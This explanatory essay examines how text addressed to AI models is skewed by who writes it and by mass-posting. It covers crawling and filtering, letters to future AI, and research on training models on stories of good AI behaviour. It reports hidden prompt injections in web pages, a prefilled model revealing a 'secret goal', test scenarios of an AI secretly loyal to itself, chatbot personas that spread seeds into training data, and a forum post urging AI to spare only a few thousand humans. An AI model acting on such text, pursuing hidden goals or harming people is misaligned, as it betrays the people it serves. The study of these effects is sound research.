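# Selection and amplification bias in text written for AI readers

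## How public text reaches a model, and two ways it can mislead

Text addressed to AI is writing whose author expects and intends an AI model to read it, in training or later. These models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text across trillions of words, much of it from public web pages, so anyone who posts online may leave some trace in a later model. A few people now write with this in mind. *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, in The American Scholar, reports that the economist Tyler Cowen has begun to think of himself as writing for AI as well as about it. Some companies, states and AI systems also publish for this audience.

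Text written for AI readers has selection bias because its writers are few and unlike the public, and amplification bias because some of them post one message thousands of times. How a model, or the people who train it, should correct for both before drawing conclusions about humanity is an open question. The answer depends partly on what happens to a web page between publication and training.

### From a blog post to a trained model

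Suppose a retired hospice nurse publishes a 900-word post, addressed to future AI systems, about what dying people have asked of her. Before the post can affect a model, a crawler has to find it. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves copies. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008, provides one of the most widely used archives of these copies for free. Its latest release, in November 2026, contains 2.2 billion pages. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which Common Crawl cites, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

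Recent commercial models still draw on Common Crawl. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists it alongside pages from the company's own crawler, GPTBot. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl and a crawler named ClaudeBot. The open web is a large source for these models, but both companies also use third-party material, some user conversations and synthetic text (text generated by AI models).

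The nurse's post may never reach an archive. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the dataset as "a sample of the web" and say the crawler generally takes a random subset of a site's pages. The crawler also ranks addresses by how close they are to the core of the web's link network, so an obscure blog gets lower priority than a well-connected one. Site owners can also block crawlers through robots.txt, a small file that lists what automated visitors may fetch. Common Crawl tries to make every monthly snapshot representative and diverse, but because it samples pages, a person who posts daily has hundreds of chances a year to appear in it, compared with none for a person who never posts.

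Developers then discard most of the crawl. The best public account of how they do it comes from Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, who released a family of models with all their data and code. They started with 252.6 billion web documents and cut the pool by 84.6% using filters for spam, adult content, odd lengths, excess symbols, internal repetition and languages other than English. They then deduplicated the corpus (the collection a model trains on) by removing identical or nearly identical documents. Developers may have to deduplicate across datasets as well as within them, because collections with different names often share an origin. For example, three of the web sources behind *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a recent small model, derive from Common Crawl.

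Two automatic classifiers then labeled the text remaining in the Olmo 3 pool, one for topic and one for quality. The quality classifier learned from good examples, which were mostly conversations with AI assistants and answers from a forum where people explain things simply, and from bad examples, which were ordinary web text. "Quality" here means something like resemblance to a helpful answer, so a reflective letter could score poorly for reasons unrelated to its honesty. Ettinger and colleagues also chose the mix of topics that made small trial models perform best on benchmarks, and that mix leaned heavily toward science and software. The final training set used about a third of the web documents that had survived deduplication.

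If the nurse's post is among them, it enters pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text from the corpus. Olmo 3's pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The next stage, midtraining, is shorter and uses selected, higher-quality data. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens for it, less than a quarter of them from general web pages. Most of the rest was mathematics, code and question-answering material that other models had generated. Few blog posts from pretraining are used again in midtraining.

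In post-training, the last stage, developers train the model on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then on tasks with a reward for success, until the text predictor behaves as an assistant with a chosen character. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and post-training elicits and refines one of them. The nurse's post normally plays no direct part in this stage, so whatever it contributed earlier has to survive post-training to affect the finished assistant.

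### Retrieval is a different route

A chatbot can also look up web pages while it answers a question, which is called retrieval. The page becomes part of the input for that conversation only, and the model itself does not change. Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so it affects every later conversation.

The companies run separate crawlers for training and retrieval. Anthropic uses ClaudeBot to gather possible training material, Claude-User to fetch pages at a user's request and Claude-SearchBot to improve search results. OpenAI similarly uses GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot. A site owner can block the training crawler and still appear in search answers. Since October 30, 2026, Anthropic has also recognised a general signal that lets owners refuse AI training without naming any particular crawler. Each refusal keeps a site's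 text out of the corpus, and the owners who refuse may not resemble those who don't.

The retrieval and training routes sometimes overlap. If a site allows both of OpenAI's crawlers, OpenAI may use a single crawl for search and training. The harder problem for an outsider is telling which route a claim took. If a chatbot repeats a website's claim the week after publication, it probably retrieved the claim through search, so the episode is weak evidence that the website changed what any model learned.

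### What weight means

A document's weight in training depends partly on how often the model meets it. In simplified form, training adjusts the parameters to reduce a sum:

total error = Σ (n × e)

The sum runs over all documents. For each one, n is the number of times the developers show it to the model, and e measures how badly the model predicts its words. A document shown seven times counts seven times in the total. The author can raise n by posting copies, if deduplication misses them. The developers can also raise it by upsampling, which means showing a model some documents more often than their share of the corpus would imply. In one scheme that Ettinger and colleagues illustrate, developers leave out the bottom 40% of documents by quality score and show the top 5% seven times. The nurse's post could land in either group without any action on her part.

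A document's effect on a model depends on both how often the model sees it in training and how much each showing changes the model's predictions. If ten thousand pages already make the nurse's point in similar words, the model predicts her sentences well, and one more showing changes the parameters very little. An unfamiliar claim produces larger errors and so larger adjustments. The cleanest definition of a document's effect is the difference in predictions between a model trained with it and an otherwise identical model trained without it. Training models to measure this for each page on the web would be too expensive, so researchers add or remove documents in bulk.

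Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a comparison of this sort. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the same web text and gave one of them extra synthetic documents, about 1% of its tokens, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. They then put each model in the role of an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The model without the extra documents chose badly 45% of the time on the main set of questions, the model with them 9%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to behave well, the rates were 34% and 9%. So a small share of a corpus can have a large effect. The researchers had, however, written thousands of documents for each scenario in that main set, which is a concentration no ordinary blogger could match. (On a second set, with no tailored documents, the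 bad choices still fell from 40% to 6%.)

### Three letters about a mayor

Selection bias occurs when the people who write differ systematically from the people you want to know about. Amplification bias occurs when a view counts for more because someone copied or mass-posted it.

A town clerk wants to know what the town's 3,000 adults think of the mayor. Three residents write in. One, who has just lost a planning dispute and opposes the mayor, sends 500 copies of her letter. The other two, who hold contracts with the town hall, each send one letter of support. Of the 502 letters the clerk receives, 99.6% are hostile.

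So he throws out the duplicates, which leaves three letters, two of them in favour of the mayor. The result has flipped, but it is still worthless as an estimate of the town's opinion, because 2,997 people have said nothing and the three who wrote all had private reasons to. Removing the copies corrected the number of letters but not the bias in who chose to write.

More letters would not necessarily help either. Say 30% of the town opposes the mayor, and opponents are three times as likely to write as supporters. Among those who write, the opponents' share will then tend toward

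(0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.56

The clerk's figure could vary widely if he has only ten letters, but with a thousand it will be close to 56%, and he will be confident in it even though it is wrong.

Now suppose he avoids selection bias by drawing 100 residents by lot, and all of them agree to write. Sixty support the mayor and forty do not, which reflects the town's views within the usual margin of error. But one of the forty mails 500 copies of the same letter. There are now 599 letters, 539 of them hostile, and a clerk who counts letters will report 90% opposition even though the group of writers was representative.

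The arithmetic shows why neither repair can stand in for the other. Write x = 1 for a resident who opposes the mayor and x = 0 for one who supports him, and let c be the number of copies that resident sends. The hostile share of the pile is

Σ (c × x) / Σ c

with both sums running over the people who wrote. Deduplication sets every c to 1 and leaves the list of people alone. Drawing residents by lot changes the list of people and leaves every c alone.

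In a training corpus, both errors have more than one cause. Developers increase c when they upsample. A mass-poster can also have an AI system reword each copy, which makes the copies harder to detect than exact duplicates. Selection continues after the text is written, because robots.txt files, link rankings and quality classifiers each remove some writers more readily than others.

### Facts, conduct and beliefs about people

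How much harm these errors do depends on what a model takes from the text. The nurse's post might contain a fact about the world, such as the year her hospice opened. It might also contain a pattern of behaviour for the model, such as never lying to a patient who asks how long he has left, or a belief about what humans are like or want, such as that most people near death care more about company than about a few extra weeks.

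One reliable witness is enough to establish when the hospice opened, and the hospice's own records can settle the matter. Mass-posting can plant false claims about facts like this, but the number of people who repeat a claim doesn't affect whether it is true.

Tice and colleagues shifted behaviour in their experiment. Their results make it a serious matter, but developers can decide that an assistant shouldn't deceive sick people without a representative sample of humanity. They can judge the conduct on its merits, test for it and train toward it, as Tice and colleagues did with documents that no human wrote.

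The claim about what dying people want is of a different kind because it is about a population. Most of the evidence for it is who holds a view and how many people do. The nurse may be right about her own patients and wrong about patients elsewhere, or about those who never spoke to her. If a thousand pages repeat her claim, a model could treat it as the common view even though it has one source. A developer can't look up the correct answer as they would a date, because someone would first have to survey people. An AI system that acts for others has to guess what they want, and The American Scholar attributes AI systems' own tendencies partly to what they absorb about human nature from their reading. Selection and amplification are therefore most concerning when they affect beliefs about people.

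Writers and researchers have taken four broad positions on text of this kind. The first is that people should add more of it. Marks and colleagues recommend this for the narrower case of AI's own character, where they would add positive AI archetypes to training data. The second is that individual writers should have whatever influence they can get. This suits the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who said in an interview quoted by The American Scholar that to write is to vote on the future of AI. The third is that post-training, or the model's own reasoning, will override most of what any writer put in. The alignment researcher Adam Scholl has described the human influence left in such a future as "rather uninspiring". The fourth is that a model, or whoever trains it, should count independent sources instead of documents, so that 500 copies of a letter weigh about as much as one.

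## Who writes to future AI models, and who does not

Few people deliberately write for AI models, and nearly all of them had a strong reason to start. Some fear AI, some adore it, some hope it will remember them, and some want to find out whether they can fool it. There is no known census of text addressed to AI, so the proportions are unknown. Outsiders know only about the documents that other people linked to or argued over, which adds a further selection bias.

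The closest thing to a count comes from Google researchers, who searched web pages saved by Common Crawl for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a page to steer any AI assistant that reads it. According to SecurityWeek, they found harmless pranks, search-engine optimisation, attempts to turn AI agents away, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. Most of this text is written for retrieval, because the people who plant instructions want them to work as soon as an assistant opens the page. The researchers searched for known patterns, so they would have missed a sincere letter to a future model, which contains none of them.

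### Letters from people who fear AI

In *Message to Any Future AI* (2017), Alexey Turchin of the Foundation Science for Life Extension tried to persuade a hostile AI not to kill everyone. He entered the text for a prize in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) and kept revising it. By September 2021 it had reached version 0.79 and about forty pages. He addresses any future AI, but mainly what he calls a Young AI, one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He considers this kind the most dangerous because it lacks understanding and is under pressure from competitors.

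Turchin asks this reader to keep humans alive and behave benevolently, which would take about a millionth of its resources. Most of his roughly forty arguments follow Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an enormous gain justifies a modest sacrifice. If survival is worth everything the AI has, then sparing humanity is worthwhile whenever it raises the AI's chance of survival by more than one in a million. It might do so, for example, if the AI is inside a simulation in which someone is testing how it treats people. Turchin adds that the AI could later reverse a decision to spare humanity, but not a decision to exterminate it. He answers the objection that humans might rebel by saying that the AI could make that risk as small as it liked.

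Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, openly judges ideas by their effect on the reader. He lists common claims that a Young AI might take too literally, including that God certainly doesn't exist, that we are not in a simulation and that human consciousness is an illusion. He objects to the first because it removes the threat of punishment. He may be right to worry, but whether a belief makes an AI safer has no bearing on whether it is true, so a model that based its picture of the world on such a list would be learning Turchin's fears.

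A commenter on the 2017 version put this to him directly. Turchin was so motivated to argue against extermination, the commenter wrote, that his arguments were "weak evidence at best". The standard rule for updating on evidence shows why:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(letter | claim true) / P(letter | claim false)

If Turchin would have written the same letter whether or not sparing humanity served an AI's interests, the letter is equally probable in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the letter is no evidence either way. Turchin replied that deals work differently, because if he offers an AI ten paperclips in return for his life, his wish to live is a reason to expect him to keep the bargain. The commenter answered that he could be bargaining in bad faith. Turchin also said that wanting an answer badly may help a person find good arguments, and that nobody should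 discount an argument without analysing it. He has a point about arguments, because a reader can check them step by step. But the commenter's objection holds when the reader has to take the writer's word for something, such as what people are like.

At the top of the letter, Turchin tells the AI to trust the latest version authorised by him or, if he dies, by a "person X", whom he won't name but thinks the AI could identify. He worried that hackers could sway a future AI with plain text, just as he hoped to, and he meant his letter to be the "first-and-last message" of this kind. But anyone could paste the same note above a different letter. Revising a web page also doesn't change the copies that crawlers have already saved, so a corpus could hold several versions that differ enough to survive deduplication.

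Turchin credits some predecessors. Rolf Nelson promised in 2007 that if people ever built a friendly AI, it would test hostile ones in simulations, so that a hostile AI could never be sure its world was real. The artist George Widener makes pictures out of digits that he thinks only a future AI will be able to solve. He hopes it will keep humans around for entertainment.

The economist James Miller brought the idea to a wider audience with *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller 2023), written with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. They published it on March 18, 2023, on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI gather. They address a machine that neither loves nor hates people but could use their atoms for something else, and they ask it to spare humanity. Killing everyone, they argue, might spring a hidden trap, would alarm other AIs that care about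 property rights, and would throw away any use for people that the machine might discover later. They detail the arguments partly to attract human readers who could improve them. They also invite those readers to share copies to influence training data, which could amplify a letter that already has a selection problem.

Chakrabarti (2025) reworked the appeal as an "Epistle to the Successors", dated April 23, 2025, and copied some sections word for word. Miller's group had also covered much of the same material as Turchin. The three letters therefore amount to fewer than three independent sources.

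Chakrabarti is the frankest of these writers about bias. The letter is meant to enter training data, an effort Chakrabarti calls probably "quixotic", and Chakrabarti concedes that living things are biased toward existing and that the letter may be an example of this. Chakrabarti also tells the AI that few people who have thought about human extinction would accept it. This claim about a population may well be true, but the letter contains no survey to support it. Just before this, Chakrabarti gives the better advice that an AI that believes it shares human values should first hold long discussions with "some reasonably representative subset of humanity".

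Fear skews all of these letters in the same direction. The writers collect reasons to keep people alive and give little space to reasons against. They also have to imagine that the reader might kill people, since otherwise they would have no reason to write. Turchin complains that existing books and papers on AI risk amount to recommendations that an AI take over the world, but his own forty pages add to the text in which an AI considers killing everyone.

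### Admirers, experimenters and provocateurs

Some people write to AI out of affection. One LessWrong post opens by greeting the AI that will find it in the training data. Its pseudonymous author, a self-described robopsychologist, supposes that this reader must be tired of hostile writing about AI and offers something more heartening. The rest is mostly text by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from a conversation in July 2024. The human asks for a screenplay in which historical figures argue about propaganda and AI disclaimers, then keeps the model writing with prompts of a few words. The author wants the future reader's company more than any action from it. The post tends to treat AI as a being with moods and an inner life, and people who doubt that view had no reason to write a similar reply.

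*An open letter to future AI* (Byrne, 2025) was more of an experiment. Preston Byrne put the letter, dated April 5, 2025, on his own site and on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a style "most likely to be picked up by AI model training runs". He laid it out like a configuration file, full of symbols and invented variables, and added a plain-English version by Grok 3, xAI's chatbot. Byrne addresses artificial minds capable of reflection and asks them to keep the message, pass it on if they like and recognise him as a conscious being. He gives his age as 41 and expects to live another 36 years, give or take ten.

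Byrne seems to want to leave a trace and to be on good terms with whoever finds it, so his text is generous. He suggests that a superintelligence would prefer the company of peers to domination, a hope for which nobody has evidence. A model may also learn something different from what he wrote. One line of the original carries the tag "credo_in_unum_Deum", Latin for "I believe in one God", and Grok's English version leaves it out. A model trained only on the translation would miss Byrne's profession of faith. Filters like those of Ettinger and colleagues also discard symbol-heavy text, so the format Byrne chose to attract training runs could lead a developer to drop the page.

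Miller's appeal also provoked a rebuttal on LessWrong. Its author considers each argument for preserving humanity, rejects most of them, and advises a future AI to keep a few thousand people in space habitats and do without the rest. The rebuttal is most likely a provocation with a sincere grievance behind it. Its long digressions about the *Terminator* films and the author's clear enjoyment of the gruesome parts suggest satire. But the author never signals a joke, professes to feel strongly about the subject, and repeatedly makes the sober complaint that people who treat animals as they do can't demand mercy from something stronger. The author still hopes for mercy, and suggests that people might avoid the conflict by not trying to enslave AI.

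A model that took the rebuttal literally would learn from a list of humanity's worst acts that malevolence is the human norm. Some of the forum's readers were unsure whether the site should host the rebuttal. One commenter who had written an early letter to future AI, evidently Turchin, said that he had endorsed Miller's letter and formally declined to endorse this one.

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested whether he could fool a chatbot. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that someone had told him a page on your own website can be enough to change what ChatGPT or Google's AI tools tell people. So he wrote an article for his little-visited personal site about which tech journalists are best at eating hot dogs, citing a made-up contest in South Dakota. For a while, the chatbots named him the best. According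 to Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, Google's AI answers later described the affair as misinformation, and ChatGPT apparently stopped repeating the claim too.

The whole episode took weeks, which points to retrieval, so it's weak evidence about training. It does show a motive that letter writers lack. A prankster selects for claims that are false and funny, or false and useful, and Germain is the easy case because he owned up. (Companies and states that write for AI in bulk want sales or influence, and they rarely give interviews about it.)

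### AI systems as authors

Adele Lopez describes a stranger group of writers in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She wanted to learn what chatbots were doing with users who became psychotic while talking to them, so she looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She kept finding users, usually of OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o, who reported having "awakened" a persona, a character that the chatbot plays consistently. The user and the persona then start posting together, with the model writing most of the words. Lopez calls these characters spiral personas because spirals are a major theme in their writing.

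The pair then usually takes up a project. Some users circulate seeds, short prompts designed to call up a similar persona in another person's chatbot. Others save spores, files that define one persona so that it can reappear later. Many publish manifestos, long treatises on spirals, recursion and consciousness. Lopez reports that many of these are explicitly intended to get their quasi-religion, Spiralism, into the training data of the next generation of models. Users often post such material across many different Reddit forums, and some set up their own forums when moderators shut it down.

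Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, then a surge at the start of April. The surge eased in August, when OpenAI retired ChatGPT 4o, although a campaign by users brought the model back within days.

One commenter argued that the users who spent a summer posting chatbots' manifestos look like misguided altruists, since anyone who believed that a trapped, sentient being needed their help might post odd text on Reddit too. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity matter, but thought that much of the users' motivation came from inflated self-importance, which the AI had encouraged. She takes seriously the possibility that the personas have wants of their own, but thinks the pattern most likely emerged without a plan. Either way, the resulting text overstates how conscious and mystical AI is, and people who just used ChatGPT for recipes that summer posted nothing to offset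 it.

The way Lopez gathered her cases limits what we can conclude from them. She collected them by hand, avoiding AI help in case the systems sabotaged the work. She gives neither a count of cases nor a rule for which accounts she examined, so we can't calculate a rate from her collection. It also leaves out people who had the same conversations but never posted. She treats certain features of the writing, such as alchemical triangles, as a good sign that a spiral persona is present, so some of the similarity among her cases comes from how she looked for them. She lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as likely predictors, but she has no comparison group. Without knowing how common these are among Reddit users in general, we can't tell whether they predict anything.

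It is harder to tell whether the cases are independent. Lopez thinks that the main themes arose separately in most instances, because users were upset to find other people publishing insights they had thought were their own. But most of those insights came from one model, so a thousand sincere people could be repeating a single source without knowing it. Seeds that spread from user to user would make the cases even less independent. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half of them produced the right sort of persona. Counting independent sources is harder here than with 500 copies of one letter about a mayor, because each case has a different account, different wording and a different person behind it.

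AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, also write for each other on Moltbook, a social network for agents. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) covers its first 23 days, when 47,379 agents produced 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments. The most active 1% of agents produced 76% of posts and comments combined. At least 48% of comments were social signalling, promotion or predictable filler, compared with under 5% of posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 60 days and 172,737 agents, of which the top 1% wrote 31.7% of posts. This share is lower at least partly because it excludes comments. The agent counts don't show how many people were involved, since one person can run many agents.

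### The indifferent

Hardly anyone sits down to write an open letter to AI in order to say that they have no strong feelings about it. A made-up example shows how much this matters. In a population of a million, suppose 5% dread AI, 5% love it and 90% are indifferent. Suppose also that one in a thousand of those who dread or love it writes a letter, against one in a million of the indifferent. That makes 50 fearful letters, 50 loving ones and, on average, 0.9 from everybody else:

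0.9 / (50 + 50 + 0.9) = 0.009

90% of the people supply about 1% of the letters. A model that took the letters at face value would estimate that humanity is evenly split between people who fear AI and people who love it. Balancing the fearful letters against the loving ones wouldn't correct this, because there are already equal numbers of each.

### People who read without posting

Most text in a corpus isn't addressed to AI and comes from a broader group of people, but it has a milder form of the same selection bias. *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles*, a 2026 report from the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that only 49% of adult social media users post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. That is about 44% of adult internet users, since 89% of them use social media. Some of the people Ofcom interviewed had stopped posting altogether.

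Some of the people who still post write far more than others. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million users left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator, from 2008 to 2020. The most active 10% of commenters wrote half of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15%. These figures leave out readers who never commented. If they were half of Naver's readers, the top 10% of commenters would be 5% of all readers.

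The inequality was greatest in political news, grew with a story's popularity, and spiked during presidential elections. A corpus is therefore least representative on contested subjects. Kim and Noh also ran a classifier over a sample of the comments and found that frequent commenters were significantly more likely to post hostile ones. A reader who judged the Korean public by its comment sections would think it angrier than it is, even if every comment were sincere and there were no duplicates.

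Other platforms show similar concentration. On X's Community Notes, where volunteers add corrections and context to posts, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) attributes 28% of notes to the top 1% of authors and 58% to the top 10%, although participation has broadened over time. Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that the most active quarter of American adults on TikTok made 98% of the public videos from American adults, and that about half of these users had never posted one. The "90-9-1" rule, by which 1% of users write most of what is online, is probably too simple. Kim and Noh point out that nobody has tested it rigorously, and the top 1% of authors on Community Notes wrote well under half of the notes.

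How much of the writing comes from a few people seems to depend heavily on the site. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) found that datasets from the same platform had similar levels of concentration even across different topics or communities, with X and Gab among the most unequal. If this holds more widely, changing the mix of websites in a corpus also changes how much of its text comes from a few people.

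Prolific writers would do less harm if they resembled the silent majority. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) summarises work by Lisa Oswald and colleagues, who argue that outspoken users can mislead observers about which way the majority leans and how varied its opinions are. They suggest showing social media users how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it. A training corpus usually lacks view counts, because a crawler that saves a page's text does not record how many people read it.

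South Koreans who don't post on Naver mostly stay silent by choice, since nearly everyone there has internet access. Many people elsewhere don't have that choice. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion don't (ITU, 2026). In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. People in cities are more likely to be online than people in rural areas (82% vs. 63%), and men are slightly more likely to be online than women (79% vs. 74%).

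Even people who post online every day may be missing from the corpus if they write in a language that is scarce on the web. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, filtered out non-English web pages. ITU counts internet users but not the languages they write in, so its figures understate how many people are missing from a corpus like that one.

Some people who write none of the training text are still described in it by others. Journalists and aid workers write about villages without internet access, and the hospice nurse from the earlier example writes about patients who will never post anything. A model learns about those patients' wishes only through what she noticed and chose to repeat.

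## The view that the remedy is to write more text

Some researchers and volunteers want to offset skewed text by adding more text to the web, because anyone with a few thousand dollars can do that, while nobody can make two billion people without internet access start posting. They worry mainly that existing writing about AI leans heavily toward disaster. They argue that enough stories and articles about AI systems that behave well would restore the balance.

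In his funding proposal *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Aaron Silverbook guessed that a training set contains about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in about 70% of it. By that estimate, there are 700 million words of bad examples and 300 million of good ones. A language model can write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars, so doubling the supply of good examples would take 3,000 novels and cost about $7,000.

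The evidence for the imbalance is thin. Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents while building a filter and found only rare instances of natural writing about well-behaved AI. But they took most of the documents from sources likely to dwell on AI risk, such as LessWrong and web pages containing science-fiction terms, so their sample can't show how common such writing is on the web as a whole.

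### How a story could change an assistant

Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher writing as TurnTrout (2025), raised the worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that text describing badly behaved AI makes models trained on it behave badly. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment. It is also often called hyperstition, a word for stories that help to make themselves true.

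The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues explains how this could happen. On this account, post-training refines one of the many characters a language model learned in pretraining. Early in post-training, the language model learns that its character, the Assistant, is an AI. It can then fill in the Assistant's personality from the AIs described in its training data, and many of those AIs, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, are bad role models.

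Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock goal in stories about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded an interest in them, so the model probably got the idea from its pretraining text. However, the prompt strongly invited a villain's answer, so the example shows that the model had learned the character but not that the character affects its ordinary work.

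They also cite a better test of the mechanism, a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. Training on these descriptions changed the model's behavior. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in models closely matches what people had earlier predicted online. The models may have learned it from those predictions, but the predictions may also have been right, or researchers may look only for the behaviour they expect. A science-fiction writer who commented on the article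 preferred the explanation that the predictions were right, reasoning that fictional AIs seek power because it is useful for almost any goal and that real ones would seek it for the same reason. If that explanation is correct, writing kinder stories would do little to prevent the misbehaviour.

### Four models with different reading

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis with four models. Of the two described earlier, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text plus synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. For the third, the researchers replaced documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the pretraining text, with other pages. The fourth trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

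The synthetic documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures and stories. In each, an AI faces a choice, picks one action and has reasons for avoiding the other. The test had 4,174 questions about choices like these. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers had generated documents for the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread to them.

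The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the bad action. For the last two columns, the researchers gave all four models the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Main questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before post-training | Main questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
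|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Writing about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

The first two rows support the premise that existing writing about AI does some harm, since the model behaved better without it. However, the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing, so the difference can't be attributed only to writing that portrays AI as a villain.

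Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. Adding bad examples raised the rate of bad choices by only six points on the main questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. But a model that has already read about many bad AIs can evidently still learn from more of them. When Tice and colleagues added bad examples only during midtraining, the rate on the main questions rose to 67%, and when they added them in a short extra stage at the end, it rose to 74%. These results count against the explanation that bad examples had little effect because the web already contained plenty of bad AIs and a model learns less from familiar text.

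Strangely, after post-training, the model that had read about bad AIs throughout its training was at 21%, well below the 34% of the model trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added the same kind of text late in training, the model stayed above the baseline after post-training, at 42% or 43%. So the proportion of good to bad text does not predict how a model will behave, and "restoring the balance" is a poor description of what the good examples do. The advice to write more good examples still holds, because the model with added good examples did best in every column.

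However, models with added good examples scored slightly lower on seven tests of general ability, by two to four points on average. The good examples also gave no protection when the researchers later trained the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which made all four misbehave more broadly. The improvement was also measured with multiple-choice questions, which are very different from real work.

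### Five thousand novels

Silverbook received his $5,000 from a programme called ACX Grants. After a trial batch of 500 novels, he summed up the plan in a progress report as "dilution of pollution is our solution" and admitted that the books "still kinda suck" to human readers.

The full corpus had 5,000 novels. According to Silverbook's announcement of the finished corpus, most retell well-known plots with a helpful AI added. In one, Huckleberry Finn has an AI companion who doesn't turn evil. Silverbook borrowed plots because the models wrote shapeless stories when they invented their own.

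His second corpus was meant to avoid competing with existing AI stories. Turner had proposed inventing a new kind of being with no bad history, training a model on stories about how good these beings are, and then telling the model that it is one of them. Silverbook's team generated 40,000 short stories about angelic creatures who always help humanity, each about 10,000 words long, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression.

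He planned to name the creatures with an obscure symbol, a diamond containing a dot. A commenter, evidently Adele Lopez, pointed out that the Spiralists she had studied used the symbol constantly. The name was supposed to have no existing associations, but a model would have been trained on manifestos containing it, written by people and chatbots who also wanted to influence training data. Geodesic Research, the group behind the experiments of Tice and colleagues, decided to use a completely new token instead.

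Geodesic then trained models on the stories, and Silverbook reported "mildly positive" results in *Special Persona Training*. The stories helped, but they seemed to work less well than dense, repetitive text stating that the angelic beings are always good and that the model is one of them. He became more pessimistic about using fiction to give an AI a character. He suspected that his stories were not nearly repetitive enough for training, though they were already too repetitive for people to enjoy, and he suggested trying something closer to a cartoon for toddlers.

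Tice and colleagues also found that the novels and short stories did worse than their own synthetic documents. They suggest this is because many of the tokens in fiction go to scenery and plot. But their documents described the same high-stakes situations as the test questions, and Silverbook's stories mostly didn't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of resembling the test. If repetition turns out to be what matters, the remedy will look much more like mass-posting than literature.

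### How much text it would take

The two corpora came to about a billion tokens, by Silverbook's count. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, their share would be

1 billion / 15,000 billion = 0.00007, or about 0.007%

Tice and colleagues tested a share of about 1%, roughly 150 times as much, which would take 150 billion tokens to reach. Generating them would cost about $2.6 million at Silverbook's estimated price, counting a token as three-quarters of a word. That is too much for most volunteers but very little for a state or a large company. The estimate also holds only if every novel gets past the crawlers, filters and deduplication.

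Even larger proposals fall short of 1%. Transformer quotes the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI takeover, suggesting that an AI given "one million stories" of good behaviour would put its makers in a great place. A million stories as long as Silverbook's would be about 13 billion tokens, or 0.09% of the same corpus. This shortfall matters less if the effect depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the corpus.

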